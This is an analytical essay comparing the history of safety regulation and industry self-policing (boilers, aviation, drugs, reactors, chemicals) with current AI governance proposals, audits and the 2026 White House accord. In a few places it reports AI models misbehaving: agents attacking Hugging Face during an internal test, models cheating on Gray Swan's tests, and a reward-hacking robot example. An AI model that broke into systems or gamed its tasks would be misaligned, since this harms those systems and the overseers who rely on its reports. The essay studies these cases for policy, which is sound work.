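| 1839–43 | 10 | 81 |
| 1847–51 | 8.7 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

The explosion rate fell only slightly during the 1840s but by almost three-quarters after the 1852 act, which is good evidence that the act worked. The rate also halved around 1838, but it had been falling since the 1820s, and Langlois and colleagues do not credit the 1838 act in their statistical analysis. They suggest that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than regulation did. The effects of technology and law are hard to separate, because the 1852 act also required steam gauges and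 so sped up their adoption.

Steamboat boilers still exploded after the act. In April 1865 the boilers of the overloaded Sultana exploded on the Mississippi about two weeks after an inspection, and more than 1,100 people died. The act also did not cover boilers on land. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon wrote rules for building boilers. Other states' rules differed, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a common code, first issued as the 1914 edition. States and cities adopted it, so legislators did not have to set technical requirements such as the thickness of boiler plates.

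### A collision, a sedative and the 737 MAX

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. A controller knew that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet on crossing routes, but he had no duty to warn them. Six months earlier, a government study group had reported that the need for better air traffic management had become critical.

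Lack of money had delayed improvements, as had rivalry between the military and the civil aviation authority, which each controlled part of the airspace. Congress paid for more radar and controllers after the collision but left control of the airspace divided. In the spring of 1958, two collisions between military jets and airliners killed 61 more people. The Federal Aviation Act, passed that August, put civil and military air traffic under one agency, which could also write safety rules.

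Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, after their mothers took it in early pregnancy. An American law of 1938, passed in response to a poisonous medicine that had killed about 100 people, let a company sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept objecting because the evidence of safety was poor. The company still gave tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors in supposed trials, and many of their patients didn't know the drug was experimental.

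Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. Opponents had weakened his bill by July 1962, when newspapers told Kelsey's story. The bill gained the votes it needed because of the thalidomide disaster, although Kefauver had written it for other reasons, and it became law in October without his main measures on prices. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval, show by proper trials that a drug worked, and obtain patients' consent to experiments. Having to show that a drug worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative.

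Before the 737 MAX crashes, Congress was moving towards looser oversight of aircraft certification. Government auditors had criticised how the FAA supervised the manufacturers' employees who did certification work on its behalf. But manufacturers wanted faster approvals, and a law signed 24 days before the first crash encouraged the FAA to delegate more of this work.

The certification law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who works on its behalf, and managers may not pressure those employees. The agency also had to review its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to a fault. Another clause required a modern cockpit alerting system on airliners certified after December 2022. As that deadline approached, Congress exempted the last two versions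 of the MAX, provided that Boeing made other safety changes.

### Reactors and recombinant DNA

Reactor designers could not wait for an accident to show how far away people should live. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed an exclusion distance around each reactor:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*,

where *R* is the radius in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need a radius of 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles, and therefore more than 900 square miles of empty land.

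The government had enough land in Idaho to keep its reactors far from people, but electricity companies needed reactors near their customers. Engineers began to enclose reactors in a strong, nearly airtight containment building, starting with a steel sphere around a prototype submarine reactor in New York State. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted containment as a partial substitute for distance. Its 1962 siting rules based the required distance on the radiation dose people nearby might receive if the fuel melted but the containment leaked only slowly. By 1966 the commission's advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Containment therefore depended on the cooling system it was supposed to back up, and regulators began to demand better emergency cooling.

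Early precaution was possible partly because only the government could own a reactor until 1954, so no company had a plant to protect from new rules. Physicists could estimate how much radioactive material a reactor held, and the atomic bombs had shown how dangerous radiation could be. Companies that later wanted to build reactors had a reason to accept regulation, because private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. One weakness was that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

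Biologists restricted their own experiments before the government did. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the work after colleagues objected. In 1974 he and ten others asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

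About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. The riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous were postponed. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of danger appeared.

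The scientists could agree partly because few laboratories did this work, most relied on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. A pause of several months was a small sacrifice for them. The organisers also left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. No disaster has happened since, but that doesn't show whether the rules prevented one or the danger was never serious. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

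### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two collections of cases in which warnings came long before action, the first in 2001 and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013. In the 2001 volume, the agency drew twelve lessons from past hazards and concluded that adequate information had often existed well before regulators acted. Sometimes the information had not reached the right people, and sometimes those people had discounted it or put short-term economic interests first.

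Asbestos is the clearest example. In the 2001 volume, Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, set out a century of warnings and responses.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports lung injuries and describes the dust as sharp and glass-like |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work |
| 1918 | American insurers are refusing to cover asbestos workers |
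| 1930 | A British study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of workers with at least 20 years' service |
| 1931 | Britain regulates dust, but only in parts of manufacturing |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers at one factory |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow only months of exposure |
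| 1969 | Britain tightens its dust rules without taking cancer into account |
| 1999 | A British ban on all asbestos takes effect, and the EU adopts a ban that members must apply by 2005 |

The 1931 asbestos rules led to only two prosecutions in 37 years. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories became less dusty over that time. Owners could therefore always argue that the sick had worked in worse conditions and that current conditions were safe, and nobody could disprove this for decades. Visitors to factory parties also met healthy pensioners, but not the workers who had died. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have avoided 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigned against such materials, but the evidence on mesothelioma was already widely accepted by 1965.

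A collection of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings are right. For its first volume, the agency asked industry for examples of needless precaution and found none it considered suitable. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later science showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

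Only four cases qualified. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some people died from the vaccine. The others were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in allowing food irradiation, and planting extra maize to make up for expected losses from a disease that did not return. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and the evidence was unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, concerns about one risk that ignored others, or choices between two risks.

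The paper's numbers can't support its conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms instead of four. More importantly, the 88 cases came from critics' lists and the missed warnings came from case studies the agency chose, so neither group is a representative sample of risks or regulations.

The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, objects that the definition leaves out scares that did damage without leading to regulation, such as the one that led parents to refuse the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The objection is fair, but the critique wrongly lists the vaccine among the unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner had classed it as an unregulated alarm.

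Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) argue in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that studying only the most visible risks produces misleading generalisations. They were criticising a book that compared American and European regulation, but the objection applies equally to *Late lessons*. To avoid the problem, they compared policies on a sample of 100 risks and found no general shift towards greater European caution, although well-known cases had suggested one. The agency did try to limit hindsight bias by asking contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the spirit of their times, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

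### What nuclear rules cost

When a safety rule stops a useful project, the people who would have benefited are hard to identify. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that American rules made reactors too expensive and left the country burning more coal and gas. The possible loss is large, since Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide, mainly by avoiding air pollution from the fossil fuels it replaced.

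The cost of building reactors rose sharply as regulation tightened. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to reactors that were already under construction, so builders had to redesign and rebuild parts of them while interest on the loans accumulated. South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly with fewer changes, reduced its costs.

But American orders had collapsed before the accident. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975, companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. They blame inflation, expensive loans and slower growth in demand for electricity. Their account of nuclear risk is less reliable. They say the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* ignored human error, but the study identified it as one of the main sources of risk.

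A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the rise in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as supervising labour. Regulation may have caused some of those expenses, since stricter rules require more inspectors and paperwork. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are stronger evidence that the regulator is not to blame for every delay and cost overrun. The NRC approved their construction and operation in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, and the project cost more than twice its original budget. Much of the delay came from an unfinished design, poor construction work and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

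The Trump administration has sided with the critics. In a May 2025 executive order, the president directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also directed it to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. Another order allowed test reactors to be approved through the Department of Energy. In June 2025 the president dismissed an NRC commissioner, which alarmed people who valued the agency's independence.

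Deadlines may well help companies with new designs, which can spend years and a lot of money on an application before they build anything. Deadlines would not have prevented the problems at Vogtle, which came after approval. The change to radiation limits is harder to judge, because the effects of very small doses are too rare to measure directly.

### AI rules before and after harm

In their 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that lawmakers should consider evidence from history, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model fail, as well as harm that has already happened. Several AI laws now take this approach, while others respond to particular injuries.

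| Law | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models, from August 2025 | Developers assess and reduce large-scale risks | Mostly anticipates harm |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks | Mostly anticipates harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Similar plans | Mostly anticipates harm |
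| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Platforms remove sexual images shared without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a request | Responds to harm |
| California's SB 243, from January 2026 | Companion chatbots have procedures for users who talk of suicide | Responds to harm, including teenagers' suicides |

The laws that anticipate harm mostly require developers to plan, test and disclose, and generally let them decide how much risk is acceptable. In that respect, they are closer to the inspection certificates of 1838 than to the exclusion distance of 1950.

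The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would go further by requiring outside audits. It would also require risk-management plans and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want national standards to replace differing state rules. The bill was introduced a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, but it came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, that was already circulating in June, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). As with Kefauver's drug bill, the proposal existed before the events that may help it pass.

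Its prospects are uncertain. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the broader draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The steamboat law of 1838 suggests that it matters whether an audit bill lets companies choose and pay their own auditors.

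### Proposals for an AI licensing agency

An audit can reveal a problem, but a licensing agency could also forbid a company to train or release a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed such an agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal nonetheless introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy.

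Supporters of an agency modelled on the NRC argue that a company under competitive pressure shouldn't have the final say on whether its own model is safe. They also point out that only a few companies train the most capable models, so an agency could supervise them closely. Opponents fear that licences would protect those companies from smaller rivals, and that slow approvals would delay useful products, as they believe happened with reactors. An American agency would also have little control over models that foreign developers release for anyone to download.

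Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in September 2026, arguing that AI safety is an engineering problem that the companies are well placed to solve, and that alarm about AI is harmful. *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) tests this view against the European cases in a set of analyses prepared largely with an AI model. The history of steamboats gives Huang some support, since boilers became safer for decades with little effective regulation. But explosions became much rarer still once inspectors had a test to apply and the power to enforce it.

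A licensing agency for AI would have difficulty choosing a test to apply. The NRC can compare a calculated radiation dose with a legal limit, but nobody can calculate from an AI model's design how much harm it will do. If the agency had to issue licences anyway, it might end up like the inspectors of 1838, who gave opinions without a standard to judge by. It could instead start with a crude rule that leaves a wide safety margin, as Teller's committee did. For example, it could require developers to test their most capable new models on computers with no physical connection to the internet, and allow a connection only after they had shown that other safeguards worked.

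## Industries that policed themselves

If no agency has a good test for whether an AI model is safe, AI companies could inspect each other, since their engineers understand the technology best. American nuclear companies have done something like this since 1979. Chemical companies tried a looser version after a disaster in their industry, with worse results.

### INPO's inspections

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged nuclear companies to set and police their own safety standards. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

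About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are INPO staff, and others do similar jobs at other companies' plants. They watch crews at work and in the simulator, read maintenance records and question managers. INPO then rates the plant on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

Chief executives of nuclear power companies see the ratings of one another's plants. They have to attend a private meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly rated plants explain what went wrong and what they will do about it. Claims Journal described the process in 2010, when officials were considering it as a model for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Michael Morris, whose company owned dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at its nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

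A poor rating also costs money. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and charges less for well-rated plants.

INPO keeps its reports private, on the theory that people admit mistakes more readily that way. Staff of the NRC, the nuclear regulator, can read them. But in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had sued for copies. The public therefore can't check whether the ratings are fair or whether a bad rating led to repairs.

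INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years and got little response. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company a damning letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

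### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why competent companies would put so much effort into inspecting bad ones. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and owners of similar reactors had to shut them for changes. Companies that had done nothing wrong suffered for another company's accident, and many executives believed a second accident would end the industry.

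If a reactor accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, now up to about $160 million per reactor.

Suppose a company can save $20 million a year by neglecting maintenance, which adds 1 in 1,000 to its yearly chance of a serious accident. An accident would cost the company $10 billion and, because the industry shares a reputation, would cost each of 40 other companies $1 billion. Neglect adds $10 million a year to the company's own expected losses, so the company still profits. But it adds $40 million a year to the other companies' combined expected losses, so they have good reason to stop it. A shared reputation gives companies a motive to police each other, but too weak a motive to behave well themselves, and they need some means of punishing neglect.

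Plants did improve. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors were running about 60 per cent of the time, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years. A plant can run constantly and still be dangerous, so the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns is a better measure of safety. That number fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s.

Executives credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with improving how plants perform, but every plant joined, so there is no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years, and owners gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that selling plants to specialist companies, mostly after 1999, raised their output by about 10 per cent. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

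### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes that Canadian companies had pioneered. The codes covered topics such as pollution, accident prevention and dealings with neighbours. Members assessed their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled no company for failing to meet the codes.

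Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions data that about 3,600 factories, owned by some 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's total with the total expected for its size and line of business.

Companies in the programme had dirtier factories than this comparison predicted, and they improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that some had joined for the reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

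Their comparison would miss any benefit that spread to non-members, and it covers only pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated that members' plants had roughly 70 per cent fewer accidents than they would have had without the programme, although they too found no benefit for pollution. Both findings fit Rees's explanation, because an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions rarely make the news. They also suggest that a voluntary programme can do some good where one company's failure harms the others.

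| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every company with a commercial reactor | A minority of chemical companies |
| Inspectors | INPO staff and people from other plants | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Price of a bad result | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, possible trouble with the NRC | Very little |
| Rivalry | At first low, since most members were local monopolies | High |

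Two industries are too few to show which of these differences matters most. Rivalry may matter less than it seems. INPO kept operating when the owners of many reactors began to compete on price around 2000, and the economist Catherine Hausman found no decline in safety at the plants that changed hands. But those companies were selling identical electricity from reactors of a few well-known designs, so they revealed little by letting a competitor's engineer inspect their plants.

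### Resident inspectors

Since the late 1970s the NRC has also stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two per site now. Once they have passed the security and radiation checks, the company must give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's. It also gives them a free office and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can't run the plant, but they report to the NRC, which can fine the owner or order a shutdown and publishes most of its inspection reports.

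An inspector who works beside the same plant staff for years may come to see things their way. Regulators call this capture when it leads an agency to serve the industry it oversees. To reduce this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays its inspectors' salaries, bars them from owning shares in nuclear companies, limits their social contact with plant staff and normally moves them within seven years. Supervisors and visiting specialists also check the plant themselves.

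These rules protect inspectors' independence better than they ensure that inspectors find problems. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors when its operators were sleeping on duty, and Davis-Besse had them while acid ate through its reactor lid. The NRC's own review found that the agency had known about the acid deposits at Davis-Besse without understanding what they meant, and that one inspector's post there had been vacant for about a year.

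### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four parts:

- The company monitors its frontier models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
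- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

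Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's text leaves open whether its steps could later become law.

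None of the accord's four parts lets one company inspect another, although Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards, so a chief executive whose company had weak controls would answer to his own board rather than to competitors.

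Another gap is the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her company sells such assessments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees accounting firms. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and may also gain from more audits, but these rules would restrain auditors.

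No federal agency yet backs the accord as the NRC backs INPO. A White House task force formally began work on 15 October, with 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate incidents being reported late. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force plans a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, which could at least give officials the information they need to act.

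The accord currently resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. It requires an outside check, which Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, but sets no penalty for failing it.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Two of the signatories have given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. It encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR takes no payment for this and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

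In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describe the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
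| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Only in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding among trade secrets. But redactions can still limit what readers can check. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster, so readers had to take METR's word for part of the conclusion. METR still criticised Anthropic, saying that one of the company's earlier reports had understated the acceleration.

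Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors. Before the terms appeared, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of them.

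The NRC tries to limit ties like these. METR has some protection, because dismissing an assessor would look bad, especially after a critical report. But an assessor that wants to keep its access may still soften a report without being asked, and readers would be unable to tell.

### Rivals with a shared reputation

Self-policing has advantages for AI. Much of what an inspector needs to know is secret or known only to the people who train the models, whose salaries governments struggle to match. Companies can also revise a test as soon as a new model makes it obsolete, while Congress may take years. And there are so few frontier developers that each could know the others' safety records in detail.

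Some AI companies may also be hostages in Rees's sense. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that reckless behaviour by one AI company puts pressure on the others to follow, and that the nuclear industry offers a model for dealing with this. A large AI disaster could well bring restrictions on every developer. A smaller one may help competitors, though, because customers can quickly switch to another model, whereas few people in Pennsylvania could choose another electricity company after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

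Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection for AI companies than it was for nuclear plants. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars to her employer. Independent assessors avoid this problem, but then the other chief executives don't see the results and can't use them to put pressure on a careless peer. The assessors could rate each company and share the ratings confidentially with all the chief executives, without the technical details.

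A company that is careful alone also risks falling behind its rivals, as Anthropic said when it dropped its promise to pause. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, therefore wants Congress to require AI companies to join a self-regulating body. His model is FINRA, which American stockbrokers have to join. FINRA writes the brokers' rules and can fine them or ban them from the business, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can overrule it. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the agency has 60 days to reverse them.

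FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on the market. A body with perhaps a dozen AI developers as members would find it much harder to suspend the largest, which might also pay a large part of the body's budget. Thomas accepts that a body this small needs strong independent directors and a supervising agency willing to step in.

An agency could also supply the missing sanction without running inspections itself. Under the plan in Ortega (2025), *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, developers would report an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could then require every relevant developer to make the resulting repairs. A company that fixed a weakness would no longer have to worry that its competitors were saving money by not fixing their own.

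## What transfers to AI and what does not

Proposals for an AI version of INPO, FINRA or the NRC assume that institutions built for reactors and stockbrokers would also work for language models. AI safety researchers were slow to borrow from older industries, and some of them think the comparison mainly shows how much harder AI safety will be.

### From cleaning robots to reactors

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's early agenda. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase in its way. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.

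"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses safety engineering's term "accident", but its remedies come mostly from machine learning. Amodei and his colleagues admire a mathematical check of the system that keeps American aircraft from colliding, but note that such checks are often not feasible for modern learned systems. Dobbe criticises the paper for concentrating on the objective, the data and the model and neglecting the people and equipment around them. He is right about the emphasis, but the paper was written for machine-learning researchers, who could change how a cleaning robot learned but had no control over the office where it would work.

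Two years later Matthijs Maas, who studies technology and law, applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. In a 2019 article on military AI, he warned that promising to keep people in control would not prevent such accidents. Dobbe's chapter on system safety followed in 2022.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the early ones are about the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. After 2023, the focus turned to everyday risk management, with works about the safety of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines. Some of these propose "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation under which developers must show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. Another draws on nuclear liability law, which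 makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Hatz suggests that the EU's AI Act and the new national AI safety institutes created a demand for such practical advice.

The delay has several plausible causes. Michael O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, points out in *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023) that programmers can repair flawed software much faster than engineers can rebuild a flawed aircraft, and that AI's failures had so far rarely killed anyone. Software companies could therefore release a system, fix it after it failed and release it again. Also, the researchers who worried most about AI were thinking about future machines more capable than people, and lessons from equipment such as relief valves seemed to have little relevance to those machines. And until companies gave models tools and customers, safety engineers had no system in operation to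 inspect.

Safety engineers complain that AI researchers borrow their words but leave out the method, as Feakins and colleagues found with safety cases. AI researchers object that methods such as HAZOP assume a clear design and no adversary. Dobbe partly agrees, calling it naive to think that system safety applies straightforwardly to AI. He thinks one of the best uses of system safety may be to show when AI is the wrong tool for a job.

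### Four readings of the same history

Dobbe and Hendrycks think most of the lessons transfer. Their best argument is that the lessons were mainly about whole systems, so it matters less that one component, the AI, is unfamiliar. In Leveson's account, the controller of a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result and an accurate model of how the process behaves. This is true whether the controller is a pilot, a thermostat or a language model.

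Dobbe applies this to a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of software that classified people by risk. The software used illegitimate information, took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. Analysts could have seen these problems without a theory of machine learning. But the system had only one job, and they could have listed in advance the ways that job might go wrong.

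Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to be manageable, as electricity was. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that races to neglect safety are an old problem. Garment factories, mines, meatpackers and steamboat owners all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs. The essay gives self-driving cars as another example, where Cruise and Uber were less careful than Waymo and both fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can be controlled without relying on a well-behaved model or on a person who approves every step. Engineers can limit what an agent can access, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold.

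As an exception, they note that regulators have been slow to act on social media, partly because it is so hard to prove that a particular feed harmed anyone. Regulators may be similarly slow to act on AI that talks to people, while AI that drives cars may follow the usual pattern.

One step in their argument looks weaker now than in 2025. They expected a system that took its instructions too literally to fail in minor jobs, and its makers to shut it down and redesign it before anyone trusted it with important ones. Yet two of the models in Gray Swan's tests cheated in more than half of their runs, and their developers had released them anyway. Cheating on a task is far from a catastrophe, but it is the kind of early failure they expected to stop a release.

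Jensen Huang of Nvidia holds a blunter version of this view. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, quotes him as saying that fears of an existential threat are "not grounded on science". Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he advised companies that can't control their models not to sell them. Huang said that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI companies put 80 per cent into capability. He supports outside auditors. He also said that if the companies really had no way to contain their experiments, they should be shut down.

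His interviewer, Ezra Klein, cited a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies said that competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Huang replied that nobody was forcing the companies to release untested products. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so holding back the product would not have prevented the attack. The comparison with Nvidia is also too favorable to AI, because chip engineers verify a design against an exact specification. Huang also has a financial interest, since he expects the computing power used for evaluation to grow tenfold and his company sells the chips.

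Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same engineering history. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare controlling an AI much more capable than people with building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against attack. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch, a chain reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond, and attackers look for cases the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would combine these difficulties, and that developers understand their models far less well than reactor designers understood their reactors. They argue that if mature fields with good theories still lose probes and reactors, a young field without a good theory should not expect to succeed at the first attempt. They want governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

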